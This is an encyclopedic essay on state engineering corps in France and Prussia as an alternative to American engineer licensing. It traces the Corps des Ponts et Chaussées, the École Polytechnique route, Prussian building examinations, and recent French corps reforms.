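# State engineering corps in France and Germany as an alternative to licensure

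## Licence, title and public employment as ways to vouch for an engineer

A state engineering corps is a permanent body of civil service engineers with its own entry, ranks, training and senior review. France has the best-known examples. In 1716 the Crown founded the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, which looked after roads, bridges and canals, and a Corps des Mines for mining and industry followed. Prussia and other German states also took engineers into public service after state examinations. During the first half of the twentieth century, American state legislatures instead made it illegal to do certain engineering work without a personal licence.

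Licences, titles and public employment all address the same problem. People who drive across a bridge did not choose its designer, and most of them could not have judged the designer's competence, so somebody has to judge it for them. *Why Licensure Matters*, published by NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards, uses this argument in favour of licences. The argument works just as well for a state school or a public employer that selects people carefully. Countries differ in who vouches for engineers, and in what those engineers may then do that other people may not.

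### Three devices

The strictest way to vouch for an engineer is the licence to practise, a legal permission that a person must get from an authority before doing, or signing for, certain work. In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) place it at the top of a scale of American occupational rules. At the bottom is registration, which only requires practitioners to file their names, addresses and qualifications with an agency before they start. Next is certification, in which a public or private body tests people and certifies those who pass, but anybody may do the work. Under licensure, it is illegal to work in the occupation for pay without first meeting the government's standards.

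"Ingénieur diplômé" in France and "Diplom-Ingenieur" in Germany are protected titles. Only people with the right qualification may use them, but others may do the same work under another description. A French deputy, Dominique Paillé, once complained that anyone could set up as a consulting engineer and that many design offices had no graduate engineer on the staff. The government replied, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 5557*, that France did not regulate access to technical engineering services.

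Public employment determines which engineers act for the state. A corps engineer's authority to draw up plans for a public road, or to inspect a private mine where the law provides for state inspection, comes from the post. An engineer who resigns loses that authority despite having the same education as before. Private engineers do not need the corps' permission to work, except where the law authorizes state engineers to inspect or approve what they build.

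An agreement between engineering bodies in Quebec and France shows how a licence differs from a title. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Refonte administrative de l’arrangement en vue de la reconnaissance mutuelle des qualifications*, Quebec reserves both the title and the practice of engineering, while France reserves a title that goes with an accredited diploma. Quebec's professional order also requires 24 months of practice under a licensed engineer and attests that the candidate has completed them. French engineers learn the same skills on the job after graduation, but no French authority supervises or certifies that stage. As a result, the agreement has stricter requirements for French engineers. A Quebec engineer with a recognised degree and membership in the order may simply use the French title. A French graduate who wants to practise in Quebec must take a course of up to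 30 hours on law and professional ethics, pass an examination on it, and complete the 24 months, which the order can shorten or waive for experience.

Although a law protecting a title does not create a licence, licences often come with a title, as in Quebec. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors traces its powers to a 1937 act that reserves the practice of engineering for licence holders and also restricts use of the word "engineer".

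### One bridge under each arrangement

Suppose that a town needs a road bridge over a river, and that only one of these devices is in force.

A state board licenses engineers after reviewing their degrees and experience and setting a written examination. A town that needs a bridge can hire any licence holder. The engineer signs and seals the drawings, and the signature is the most important part of the arrangement because it ties one named person to the design. It does not guarantee that anyone else has checked the calculations. A public authority may review the plans before approving them, but it could have that power without licensing. If the bridge falls, the engineer and the firm answer for it in court, and the board can bar the engineer from this kind of work by withdrawing the licence.

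Where the law protects only the engineer's title, a designer who holds it has been examined by an accredited school. The town will probably insist on a graduate, but it is free to hire an able builder with no diploma. The town, an insurer or the building authority decides what checks the design gets. After a collapse, the courts decide under the general law who must pay or go to prison, but the designer keeps the diploma.

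Where the state employs the engineer, the town does not hire its own. A corps engineer whom the state selected, trained and promoted draws up the design, a superior reviews it, and for large works a council of senior engineers reviews it too. The body that vouched for the designer therefore also checks the design, which a licensing board or a school does not do. The weakness is that the state is owner, designer and reviewer at once, so when a bridge falls it begins by investigating itself. Superiors can discipline the engineer, the state can compensate the victims, and a prosecutor may still bring charges, but there is no separate board whose approval the engineer could lose.

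In practice, bridge projects combine licences, titles and public employment. American highway departments employ licensed engineers, French corps engineers hold protected diplomas, and German authorities can send a private designer's calculations to an independent checking engineer.

### The American licence and the story of disasters

Wyoming passed the first state law licensing engineers in 1907. McGuirt (2007) recounts in *The Professional Engineering Century* that the state engineer, Clarence Johnston, had found lawyers and notaries doing the work of engineers and surveyors on the maps required with applications for irrigation water, and that the records were full of errors. Other states followed over the next forty years, ending with Montana in 1947. An American engineer now needs a licence to practise as a consultant, to take responsible charge of engineering work, or to submit plans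 to a public authority for approval.

Much engineering in the United States does not require a licence. Hur and colleagues write that employers opposed strict rules and accepted licensing on condition that they could keep using unlicensed people for most tasks. According to Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*, every state except Arkansas and Oklahoma still has some kind of exemption. Hur and colleagues report that 44 per cent of American civil engineers held a licence in 1995 and 31 per cent in 2012, but the two figures come from different sources, so they are weak evidence of a decline. The share was much lower among electrical and industrial engineers, at about 9 per cent in 2012.

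These licensing laws are usually explained as a response to disasters. In March 1928 the St. Francis Dam in California collapsed and killed more than 400 people, and in 1937 a gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, killing about 300. NCEES describes these two events, and similar ones elsewhere, as a catalyst for licensing laws in those states and throughout the country.

The claim that disasters led to licensing holds up for California and Texas, but not for the rest of the country. California created its board the year after the dam failed, and Texas acted within months of the New London school explosion. Wyoming, however, legislated because of bad maps, and Louisiana, Florida and Illinois followed by 1915. Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, finds that 40 states already regulated some or all engineers at the time of the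 explosion. She also notes that bills could take more than four years of discussion elsewhere but passed much faster in California and Texas. Disasters therefore explain when a state passed its law better than why it chose licensing.

The American Society of Civil Engineers backed the Wyoming bill but otherwise resisted state licensing until 1910, when it issued its own model law, partly so that civil engineers could shape which parts of their work were regulated. David Steinman, a bridge builder who campaigned for licensing in the 1930s, said the laws served both public safety and "the protection of the good name of the profession". Economists have long argued over which motive counted for more. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2005) examined eleven occupations in the Progressive Era, the reform period around 1900, and found that the evidence fitted buyers' difficulty in judging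 quality better than practitioners' self-interest as an explanation for licensing. Nicholas Carollo and colleagues, in 2025 work summarised by the Cato Institute, found some evidence of both. Occupations with more complex and autonomous tasks were more likely to be licensed, and were licensed earlier. But in nine major occupations, the founding of a state professional association also raised the probability of regulation by 20 percentage points within five years.

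### Why France and Germany matter to that story

Disasters do not by themselves lead countries to license engineers. The French dams at Bouzey and Malpasset failed in 1895 and 1959, and an explosion at the Oppau chemical works in Germany killed more than 500 people in 1921, but neither country responded with a general licence for engineers.

France protected the diploma title in 1934. Le Bot and Michel (2020), in *Le travail des ingénieurs en entreprises*, group that law with measures taken in Belgium, Spain, Italy and England between 1923 and 1934, and connect them all with the slump of the 1930s and a fear of unemployment among engineers. Governments everywhere, they write, were trying to restrict access to the title if they could not restrict access to the profession. They do not link the measures to a dam collapse. The Malpasset dam collapsed a quarter of a century later, and the French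 government was still telling deputies like Paillé that engineering services were open to all.

A disaster puts pressure on a government to act, and what it does seems to depend a good deal on the institutions it already has. Didier (2019), in *Engineering and Business Ethics*, offers a reason why France did not readily turn to licensing. The Revolution abolished the self-governing bodies of trades and professions in 1791, but the corps of state employees survived. A French minister who wanted reliable engineers already employed some, and had no independent profession that he could ask to police itself. This explanation is persuasive for the nineteenth century but weaker after it. French doctors received an order with public powers in 1941, and France now has sixteen such orders. It could have created one for engineers too, but did not.

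Germany is harder to explain by national tradition. Didier draws on two French sociologists, Claude Dubar and Pierre Tripier, who contrast the French corps under the king with a self-governing brotherhood of equals, which they find both in old German law and among the Puritans who settled North America. By that account, Germany and the United States should have treated engineers the same way, but the German states, above all Prussia, relied on their own examinations and officials.

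### The limits of comparing countries

France, Germany and the United States differ in much besides their engineers' credentials. If French dams or German boilers turned out to be safer than American ones, the cause might be the corps or the examinations. It might equally be how much the state builds for itself, how courts treat a builder after a collapse, what steel was for sale, or safety rules that apply to a dam or boiler no matter who designs it.

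In *Knowledge and Professional Identity in Engineering*, Downey and Lucena (2004) review a study of nineteenth-century engineering by the historian Eda Kranakis. She found that French engineers thought mathematical theory should come before experiment and design, while Americans relied on experiment and practice and cared first about making something that worked and sold. These different approaches could explain a difference in how often structures failed as easily as engineers' credentials could. Downey and Lucena also cite the sociologists Peter Meiksins and Chris Smith, who argue that no single definition of an engineer fits all industrial capitalist countries. This makes it hard to compare the number of engineers, or accidents per engineer, across countries.

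The rules are also hard to classify. The European Commission's *Mutual evaluation of regulated professions* (2015) counted 22 countries that regulated civil engineers, under 99 different categories. France had notified no such profession. Germany had, because its states protect the engineer's title and reserve certain building tasks. The United Kingdom was also listed, although its law reserved only work on reservoirs, aviation and nuclear facilities. Denmark was listed for a few building tasks, such as designs in the highest hazard class, yet Euroguidance France's *La profession d’ingénieur en Europe* (2015) describes it as a country where the law protects neither the engineer's profession nor the title. Both descriptions can be right, since the first concerns particular tasks and the second concerns engineers as a whole.

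Comparing one country before and after a licensing law is similarly difficult. Leland Teschler, an editor at the trade magazine *Machine Design*, credits the registration of engineers with the decline of American boiler explosions, from more than one a day in the late 1800s to a rarity now. Over the same century, boilermakers got better steel, engineers wrote boiler codes, insurers sent inspectors, and electric motors replaced much of the steam power. The two states that licensed engineers after disasters also took other safety measures. After the St. Francis failure, California set up a dam safety programme that covered municipal dams. After New London, Luna notes, Texas required gas suppliers to add a strong-smelling compound so that people would notice leaks. Either measure may have saved more lives since than licensing has.

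Case histories avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on national averages. The record of a single dam failure can show who approved the design, who had the power to refuse it and what happened to them afterwards. But it cannot show how many failures were prevented because someone refused a bad design.

France and Germany combined public employment with demanding examinations. The elite French schools admitted only the top performers in a competition heavy with mathematics, and Prussia examined its building officials before appointing them. In the American system, a candidate takes an exam on fundamentals, works for four years, and then takes a second exam on practice. Everyone who meets the standard gets a licence, but the licence doesn't come with a job. French candidates competed, before they had designed anything, for a fixed number of school places that led to a career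 with the state.

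## How the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées selected, trained and supervised its engineers

The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, later known for its mathematical entrance competition, started without a school or an examination. On 1 February 1716 the royal council for domestic affairs dismissed all 11 inspectors general and 22 engineers who looked after the kingdom's roads and bridges, and created 26 posts in their place. In *2016 Tricentenaire des Ponts et Chaussées* (Comité d'histoire, 2016), a French ministry's volume for the corps's anniversary, the historian Stéphane Blond finds that the main motive was to save money after the War of the Spanish Succession. The annual cost of salaries and travel fell from 117,900 livres to 57,800. The Crown could dismiss the men at will because, unlike the officers of the old monarchy, they did not own their posts.

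The new posts fell into four ranks. One inspector general oversaw all public works, and an architect with the title of first engineer directed the technical side. Three inspectors divided the kingdom's building sites among themselves. Below them, 21 engineers each took charge of a *généralité*, or tax district, while provinces that managed their own taxes appointed and paid their own engineers. A decree of 1713 had already separated the engineers who design and build from the inspectors who check them, in order to reduce poor maintenance and bad workmanship. After 1716, four inspectors did the checking that eleven had done before, but they belonged to a permanent hierarchy with a technical head. In Blond's view, that technical head turned a group of employees into a corps.

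### A mapping project that needed a school

The corps at first had no way to train engineers, so its early members had mostly learned their trade in civil or military architecture. Jacques Gabriel, who became first engineer in 1716, was the son of a royal architect and a pupil of Jules Hardouin-Mansart, Louis XIV's architect.

In 1744 Daniel-Charles Trudaine, the finance official in charge of roads and bridges, set up a drawing office to survey and plan the roads of France. It produced a large collection of road maps, the Atlas de Trudaine. According to *Students and engineers*, a history on the École des ponts et chaussées' website, the maps were hard to produce because the corps had too few engineers. The decree of 1716 had provided about one engineer for each district, who already had roads to maintain and sites to run. Trudaine needed more people who could measure and draw, and he had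 to train them himself.

Trudaine chose Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, the engineer of the Alençon district in Normandy, who had already set up a drawing office there for his own road surveys. A royal order of 14 February 1747 put Perronet in charge of Trudaine's office and the training there. The École des Ponts et Chaussées dates its founding to that order, and Perronet directed the school until he died in 1794.

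### One pupil's path before the Revolution

Gaspard de Prony's career shows how an engineer got into the corps before the Revolution. A provincial notary's son with a passion for mathematics, he entered the École des Ponts et Chaussées in April 1776 against his father's wishes. Konstantinos Chatzis, a researcher at the school, describes his career in the Comité d'histoire volume.

Perronet chose the pupils himself after an informal interview, and Prony took no entrance examination. The state employed pupils from the day they started, so a young man without a fortune could afford to spend years learning.

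The school had around fifty pupils and no teaching staff, according to the École nationale des ponts et chaussées' *The School in History*. The more advanced pupils taught the others geometry, algebra, conic sections and calculus. Perronet told these pupil-teachers which books to use, and the rest of the class had to read them before each session. Prony was soon teaching his classmates analysis and mechanics. But leading architects of the day taught architecture, and pupils went to practitioners outside the school for technical subjects.

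Pupils competed against one another throughout their schooling. The École des ponts et chaussées' *Teaching and research* lists three competitions a year, in subjects from geometry to hydraulics and calculus. Chatzis also describes annual contests in which pupils drew up projects like those they would later meet at work. In the summer they went to the provinces to help serving engineers with their daily tasks, and this site work took up about a third of their training. Many also worked on Trudaine's maps.

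The school decided when each pupil finished by weighing their rate of work, earlier studies, outside courses, summer assignments, teaching and competition results. Pupils usually stayed five to seven years, but could stay as few as four or as many as twelve. Of about 700 who entered between 1750 and 1789, a little under half joined the corps.

Prony rose quickly. In September 1780 he became a *sous-ingénieur* (junior engineer) and left Paris for a provincial post. Perronet brought him back in 1783 as an assistant. He became a chief engineer in 1791 and an inspector general in 1805, which gave him a seat on the council that reviewed the corps's projects. He kept the seat until his death in 1839.

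Senior members of the corps watched a candidate calculate, draw, teach and work on building sites for several years before the corps appointed him. This showed them more than most written examinations could. But the system relied heavily on Perronet's judgement. He picked the pupils, chose the books and ran the school, and from 1747 he was secretary of the assembly that reviewed the corps's designs. Prony was his protégé, but a pupil whom Perronet overlooked had nobody outside the school to appeal to.

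### The École Polytechnique and the nineteenth-century path

The Revolution broke up this arrangement. The best pupils left for the army, and the school could no longer train the rest. After Perronet's death his successor, Jacques-Élie Lamblardie, proposed a preparatory school that would teach the basic sciences to all the country's engineers. It opened in 1794 as the École centrale des travaux publics and soon took the name École Polytechnique. Its founders intended it to replace the existing engineering schools, but the École des Ponts survived as a school of application, where pupils went after Polytechnique to learn how to use mathematics and physics to design and build public works.

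Future engineers now competed for a place at Polytechnique, where they took courses in general science and sat an examination on leaving. The corps rejected some graduates and accepted others, who entered the École des Ponts as pupils of the corps. A few of those it rejected still attended lectures there as "free students", with no claim to a post.

Prony became director in 1798 and ended the practice of pupils teaching each other. An imperial decree of 25 August 1804 gave the school 60 pupils and three professors, who taught applied mechanics, architecture with drawing, and construction together with stone-cutting. A council that met monthly ran the school. It consisted of three inspectors general (one of them the director), a chief engineer and the professors, so the inspectors who supervised working engineers also helped train new ones. Henri Navier, one of the founders of the modern theory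 of structures, took over the mechanics course in 1819. The school later added administrative law (1831) and political economy (1847) because it wanted its engineers to be good managers too. Pupils continued to spend part of each year on public works.

The corps had grown from a few dozen engineers to several hundred by 1804, when a decree split Napoleon's empire into 18 divisions and assigned inspectors to them. A newly posted engineer answered to a chief engineer, and an inspector supervised both. A decree in 1851 created a second school council to oversee the quality of teaching and provisionally rank the pupils.

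The new path through Polytechnique depended less on one man's favour. But the decisive selection now came before any site work, whereas the old school had turned away more than half of its pupils after seeing them on the job. A small group still vouched for the engineers. For many years Prony examined pupils as they left Polytechnique, directed the school they went on to, and sat on the council that would judge their projects.

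### The assembly that judged projects

From 1747, the inspectors and the main engineers living in Paris met every Sunday at Trudaine's house to discuss plans for new works, inspectors' reports and administrative measures. Perronet, as secretary, wrote up the sessions, sometimes with drawings. According to Vincent Doom and Stéphane Rodriguez-Spolti in the Comité d'histoire volume, the revolutionary Constituent Assembly kept the body and gave it a legal basis in 1791, and it took the name Conseil général des ponts et chaussées in October 1804.

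The decree of August 1804 set out the council's powers, which stayed much the same until 1940. The council gave its opinion on plans for public works, disputes about water mills, and any engineering or accounting question that the administration sent to it. The administration had to consult it on every legal dispute that was going to the minister or to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, for a decision. Its opinions were advisory, so an engineer's project did not strictly need its approval. From 1832, though, the minister presided over the council, and an engineer whose plans it had criticised would have had little hope of getting the minister to approve them.

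In 1845, for example, the engineers of the railway from Paris to the Belgian frontier wanted to carry out additional works at its Paris terminus, which opened as the Gare du Nord the next year. Frissard, a member of the council, examined their project and reported on it to the council, which recorded its opinion in its register of deliberations with thousands of others. Later in the century, specialised sections that met at least once a week handled most business, and the minister chose which matters were important enough for the full council.

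The council also sat as a committee to consider the affairs of the corps's staff, particularly disciplinary cases. The body that reviewed an engineer's bridge could therefore also have a say in his career, which gave him a strong reason to design carefully and accept corrections. It may also have discouraged him from arguing with a senior colleague who was wrong. During the First World War the government created a rival council for technical questions, but the older one remained dominant in appointments, promotions and discipline, and the rival disappeared in 1940.

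The archives hold about 2,500 registers from the assembly and the council, dating from 1743 to 1988. For 1838 to 1888, they include minutes of points members raised in debate that the official record left out. The registers show how thoroughly senior engineers reviewed their juniors' work, but not how often the reviewers shared a junior's mistake. Nearly all the reviewers had learned mechanics at the same school, and the failure of the Bouzey dam in 1895 tested this kind of review.

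### Conducteurs and outside students

Works supervisors called *conducteurs*, a lower grade of state employee, did most of the daily supervision on site, rather than the engineers of the corps. According to the École des ponts et chaussées' *Find a Ponts engineer*, *conducteurs* entered through their own competition, often starting as clerks. Some rose late in their careers to the second or third class of engineer without having attended the school.

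The school eventually let conducteurs earn its diploma, though its own histories differ about when. One dates a special competitive examination for them to the mid-nineteenth century. The other cites a decree of 18 July 1890 that let conducteurs with six years' service sit the competition for outside candidates. Those who graduated counted as engineers of the corps. The route was narrow, but it allowed the state to promote people whose practical ability it had already seen, as Perronet's school had once done with all its pupils. After the First World War, the state engineers of public works replaced the conducteurs, and in 1953 the ministry decided to set up a separate school for this new corps.

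In 1878 the government launched the Freycinet plan, a ten-year programme of local railways and canals, but could not recruit enough engineers and conducteurs to carry it out. It therefore created a temporary staff for about twelve years, with its own competitive recruitment. Some of these recruits had studied at the École des Ponts without belonging to the corps.

Foreigners had attended lectures at the École des Ponts et Chaussées since the eighteenth century, usually on the recommendation of an embassy or a prominent person, and at first they had to sit at the back of the class. The decree of 1851 created a category of external students, French or foreign, who had not been to Polytechnique. The school initially chose suitable people from the foreigners already attending and later introduced a competitive examination. Many external students struggled with the courses, so the school started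 preparatory classes in 1875. Most external students were foreigners until about 1879, because French candidates still preferred the route through Polytechnique and the corps.

External students took the school's courses and earned a diploma, but the diploma did not bring a state post. The corps engineers protected this distinction, and in 1894 the school refused to let external graduates call themselves civil engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées, giving them the title of civil construction engineer instead. External graduates did not receive a title with the school's name in it until 1934, the year of the national law on engineers' diplomas.

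In 1920 the school's council saw no obstacle to admitting women, but in the 1930s its members reversed that view, arguing that "it takes men to manage construction sites". The first woman entered in 1959, as an outside student. Because Polytechnique did not admit women until 1972, the first woman to study as a pupil of the corps graduated only in 1977.

### What the system taught engineers about themselves

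The training also gave engineers a shared idea of their role. *French engineers and social thought, 18–20th centuries* (Picon, 2007) traces that idea to the army. The first French engineers were officers who built fortifications, and most of them were nobles. They believed that their courage and knowledge made them an elite, and they took their authority from the king rather than from the people their work affected. The civil corps inherited this sense of being an elite, but the school and later Polytechnique based it on examination results instead.

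The engineers' mathematics also came from the education of young noblemen, who needed arithmetic and geometry for artillery and fortification. Picon stresses that French engineers therefore saw mathematics as a tool for practical questions. He thinks Kranakis's otherwise excellent comparison, in which French engineers put theory first, misses this crucial point. The two views are compatible, because an engineer can begin with theory and still care mainly about practical results. But Picon's view better explains why French state engineers applied calculation to subjects far from construction, such as economics.

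In the eighteenth century the engineers also came to see themselves as judges. An engineer deciding where a road should go had to find the public interest among many private ones, much as a magistrate weighs the claims of the parties. In the Comité d'histoire volume, Picon draws his evidence from the school's essay contests. In 1785 pupils had to say whether a great captain or a great magistrate was preferable, and Picon reads the question as inviting a comparison between the engineer and the judge. The corps engineer François-Michel Lecreulx recommended long straight roads as the best proof of impartiality, since a landowner could hardly claim that a straight line had been drawn to harm him.

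The pupils wrote these essays for a competition that Perronet and his deputies set, so the essays are better evidence of what the school wanted to hear than of what its engineers privately believed. Villagers did not see the engineers as neutral judges. From 1738 the Crown built its roads with the *corvée*, unpaid labour required of peasants, and the engineers who directed it became deeply unpopular. In their 1789 lists of grievances, many communities asked the king to abolish both the corvée and the administration of the Ponts et Chaussées. An engineer who thought of himself as a fair and enlightened judge could dismiss such complaints as prejudice.

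Picon sees a drawback in the system, which is that state engineers learned to think their authority did not depend on popular consent. They never regarded direct democracy as a natural way to make large technical decisions, and he gives French nuclear policy as the most recent example. He also finds that the profession persistently refused to believe that political and social conflict could be productive. Around 1830 many engineers joined the followers of Saint-Simon, who wanted a society organised around scientific and industrial competence. The movement attracted them partly because it promised an end to violent conflict between rich and poor.

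Picon defines technocracy as a tendency to put technical competence above political legitimacy and rational administration above public debate. By this definition, he finds the first clear cases among French engineers in the early twentieth century, rather than at the corps's founding. A notable case is X-Crise, a group of Polytechnique graduates who responded to the slump after 1929 by calling for government based on science and technology. Other historians, including Bruno Belhoste and Konstantinos Chatzis, also use the word for earlier periods. The economist Friedrich Hayek traced modern technocratic ideas to Saint-Simon's followers, but Picon objects that technical experts in the Saint-Simonians' ideal society would have answered to a spiritual authority.

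Even in the 1960s, when state engineers planned new towns and a nuclear programme with more authority than ever, they did not try to do away with politics. Picon attributes this to the trust politicians already placed in them. American systems analysts of the same period had no such standing and went further in trying to replace political decisions with rational methods. Picon also warns against attributing too much to the state corps. Spain and Russia had strong state engineering too, and by the end of the nineteenth century French engineers in private firms shared much of the state engineers' outlook.

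In the nineteenth century, French opponents accused the corps of holding back innovation and pointed to Britain, then the leading economic power, where private civil engineers ran public works. After 1968, a younger generation was less willing to accept plans that state engineers made in the name of the public good. Picon thinks the corps never fully recovered its confidence.

### The corps since 2009

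In 2008 the government replaced the Conseil général des ponts et chaussées with a council for the environment and sustainable development, whose vice-president was also head of the corps in 2016. The corps merged with the state's rural and forestry engineers to become the Corps of Bridges, Waters and Forests. The Ministère de l'Agriculture's *Ingénieurs des ponts, des eaux et des forêts* (2025) gives the merged corps's founding statute, a decree of 10 September 2009, and the routes of entry.

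Polytechnique students still enter the corps according to their rank on leaving, a route that its nineteenth-century engineers would recognise. The online encyclopaedia article *Corps of Bridges, Waters and Forests* puts the share of recruits who enter on their final ranking at around 50 per cent, though this figure is only a rough guide. Students of the écoles normales supérieures, which train researchers and teachers, take a separate competition, and civil servants already in post can join through a professional selection.

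The corps recently nearly lost its separate existence. President Emmanuel Macron merged several senior administrative corps, including the prefects and the diplomats, into a single body of state administrators, and he promised several times to abolish the technical corps too. According to La Lettre's *Mines, ponts, armement* (2024), the Corps des Mines fought hard to keep its special status, and its success saved the other technical corps. Michel Barnier's government revived the reform in a milder form in late 2024.

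The result was the *Décret no 2025-822 du 12 août 2025* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025. It covers four technical corps: armaments, mines, bridges with waters and forests, and official statistics. The corps remain separate but now have the same three grades, the same conditions for promotion and a joint governing body. The government took these principles from its earlier reform of the general administrators. Promotion in the bridges corps, which the old Conseil général had helped to decide, now follows the common rules.

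The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Arrêté du 16 janvier 2026 fixant les modalités d'organisation* (2026) sets the tests for an external competition based on qualifications and previous work. The *Arrêté du 17 juin 2026* (2026), on the training of student engineers, cites the common curriculum for senior public officials that the government introduced in 2023. The École des Ponts has belonged to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, alongside the École Polytechnique, since July 2024.

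Members still receive their rank from the head of state. In the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décret du 26 août 2026 portant nomination et titularisation* (2026), the President of the Republic appointed and confirmed engineers of the corps on the report of the Prime Minister and the ministers for ecology and agriculture.

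## How Prussia examined its building officials

Prussia put more weight on examinations than France, whose corps picked its engineers young and trained them in its own school. Candidates for a Prussian state building post took the examinations after they had studied and worked on building sites.

The body that held these examinations grew out of the Oberbaudepartement, a senior building department that checked plans and costs. Prussia set it up in 1770 inside the General Directory, the kingdom's central administration. Until then, local offices under the provincial authorities had handled the state's building projects. According to Nägelke and Welzbacher's history of the Prussian building administration, *Staatsaffäre Architektur* (2024), the new department gave these offices guidelines, designed the most important works itself, and sent its members out on inspections.

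### Why the state wanted tested builders

The department's guiding idea was *Bauökonomie*, or building economy. In the narrow sense this meant sound buildings for little money, and the officials promoted rammed earth and plank roof trusses. In a wider sense it covered all of the state's planning, from the routes of roads and waterways to which town should have a law court.

Supervision also took a lot of time. Before the railways, an inspection journey could keep a senior official away from Berlin and his ordinary work for weeks or months. The department therefore looked for ways to keep provincial work up to standard with as few journeys as possible. Nägelke and Welzbacher identify two: it issued norms and model solutions, and it made sure that future officials learned its procedures during their training. Officials whom the state had trained and tested needed less supervision.

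Prussia's central building authority reviewed provincial officials' designs under a procedure that was settled by the 1840s and remained essentially the same until the 1930s. Provincial officials designed small buildings such as schools and submitted the plans and cost estimates to the central authority, which approved them, sometimes after making changes. For railway stations, courthouses and other large works, the central authority usually made the preliminary design itself. The provincial authorities could plan cheaper works on their own, up to a limit that stood at 50,000 marks in 1911. Historians know much less about the years before 1840, because little survives from that period except internal notes.

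Karl Friedrich Schinkel, Prussia's most famous architect, signed an 1826–27 drawing of a proposed department store on Unter den Linden in Berlin, and scholars long took the design for his own. The historian Reinhart Strecke found from the files that Schinkel had only checked the project as a member of the Oberbaudeputation, which had succeeded the Oberbaudepartement in 1804. An assistant, Heinrich Bürde, probably drew it. Unlike an American engineer's seal, Schinkel's signature recorded the approval of an office.

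King Frederick William III founded the Bauakademie in 1799 to train future officials. *Historical Outline*, an older English account of German technical education, describes it as a school for public works officials that made no distinction between architects and engineers. It taught no chemistry and little higher mathematics. From 1836 the school and the state building authority shared a new building designed by Schinkel. *The School of Architecture in Berlin (c. 1835)*, from German History in Documents and Images, says they moved because their old quarters were too small to show the public their drawings, maps and models.

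### A candidate of the 1830s

Georg Erbkam, born in 1811, studied at the Berlin school in 1832 and 1836. It had just reopened under stricter rules as the Allgemeine Bauschule, a name it kept until 1849. Salge's *Regulations for the Allgemeine Bauschule* translates and annotates the rules of 8 September 1831, which set out the path for candidates like Erbkam.

A candidate for a state building career first had to qualify as a surveyor. He had to submit the results of a field survey examination, to prove that he could carry out every kind of measuring and levelling, and to have reached a set class at an academic secondary school. He applied in writing by 15 March and in April sat an entrance examination, open to the public, which tested his surveying again even if he already had the certificate.

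The basic course lasted two years and trained the student as a *Land- und Wegebaumeister*, a master builder of rural buildings and roads. He spent 30 to 41 hours a week in class. In the first half-year he took physics, building construction, perspective, architectural and landscape drawing, and a course on ancient monuments. The mathematician Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet taught him trigonometry and geometry. Chemistry, botany, statics and simple machines followed in the second half-year. The school gave a leaving certificate only to students with marks of "good" or "excellent", and it could refuse one to a student who had missed classes, even if the absences were not his fault.

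The Berlin school charged 130 thalers for two years. Salge estimates that this was roughly what a family of four needed to survive for twelve to eighteen months, and that the fees helped put the school out of reach of about 80 per cent of Berlin's population. By contrast, the state had employed the pupils of Perronet's school in Paris from their first day. Enrolment in Berlin fell from 99 in the last term before the reform to 32 in 1832–33 and 26 in 1835–36.

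After the course, students did practical work, many of them supervising building sites in Berlin or the provinces as *Kondukteure*, or foremen. The Oberbaudeputation then examined the candidate and, if he passed, made him a master builder. To design urban and state buildings or larger waterworks, he needed the higher rank of building inspector, which required a third year of study for another 60 thalers and a second examination before the same body. Salge puts the whole training at five to six years at least. Erbkam qualified as an inspector in 1841, nine years after he first appears at the school, and rose to be a senior government councillor. Another student, Theodor Weishaupt, left the school in 1839, qualified in 1843 and went into railway construction.

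The Oberbaudeputation had its own school in Berlin, but graduates of other institutions, such as the Academy of Fine Arts in Munich, could also register for its examination. The rules promised preference in hiring to students whom the Berlin school recommended for their knowledge, diligence and good behaviour. The Oberbaudeputation would also review a candidate's plans for the rest of his career, so he had good reason to learn its tastes.

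### The rules of 1892 and 1906

In 1879 the Prussian government merged the Bauakademie with Berlin's trade academy to form a Technische Hochschule, a state technical college of university rank. Such colleges now did the teaching, and the states had to decide how much of the examining to leave to them.

Württemberg, in the south-west, still held state examinations at several stages. Its *Bestimmungen über die Staatsprüfungen im Baufache (Hochbau-, Bauingenieur- und Maschineningenieurfache)* of 1892 provided for a preliminary examination in mathematics and science, followed by a first and a second state examination. Candidates specialised in building, civil engineering or mechanical engineering.

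Prussia also had two main examinations under its rules of 1900. Technical examining offices in Aachen, Berlin and Hanover held the first, which new rules of 1 April 1906 replaced with the college diploma. A candidate needed the degree of Diplom-Ingenieur from a Prussian technical college, or from Brunswick or Darmstadt by agreement with those states. The state continued to hold the second examination. The *Amtsblatt der Königlichen Regierung zu Düsseldorf* (1906), the official gazette of a Prussian district, prints the new rules in full.

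Candidates applied to the minister of public works within six months of their diploma. The ministry asked for a certificate of good conduct and a medical report, with eyesight standards for everyone who might work on railways or waterways. It also wanted proof that the candidate could support himself for four years in a manner that suited his position. Trainees could receive pay only while they supervised construction or designed machinery, and then only if funds allowed.

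A successful applicant swore an oath and became a *Königlicher Regierungsbauführer*, roughly a royal trainee in government building, and lost the title if he left. Civil engineers and architects then served at least three years. In the first year they learned to prepare and run a building site, did surveys on their own, and worked on designs and estimates. Railway engineers spent that year in railway operations. After that, trainees spent eighteen months helping to direct construction, three months in a local inspectorate's office, and three months with a provincial authority, where they helped to check other people's designs. Mechanical engineers served two years and three months. They spent at least the first three months on a locomotive footplate and had to pass the driver's test.

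Each trainee kept a log of his work, which his supervisor checked and certified every month. Each supervisor also wrote a report on him, and a technical councillor of the provincial authority confirmed it. The head of the authority could ask the minister to remove a trainee for bad conduct or persistent laziness.

The state examination took place before the Royal Technical Examining Office in Berlin and had three parts:

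- a design project done at home, with drawings and a full justification, in six months for architects and four for engineers
- three days of smaller problems, solved under supervision
- a two-day oral examination.

The oral examination tested hydraulic and road engineers on rivers, canals, harbours, town drainage, water supply, bridges and machinery. Every candidate also had to know how the state administration worked and which laws mattered most in his own branch. Architects and civil engineers also answered questions on tenders and accounts, and mechanical engineers on workshop bookkeeping. A candidate who failed the home project twice was permanently barred from state service. Candidates could repeat the other parts once.

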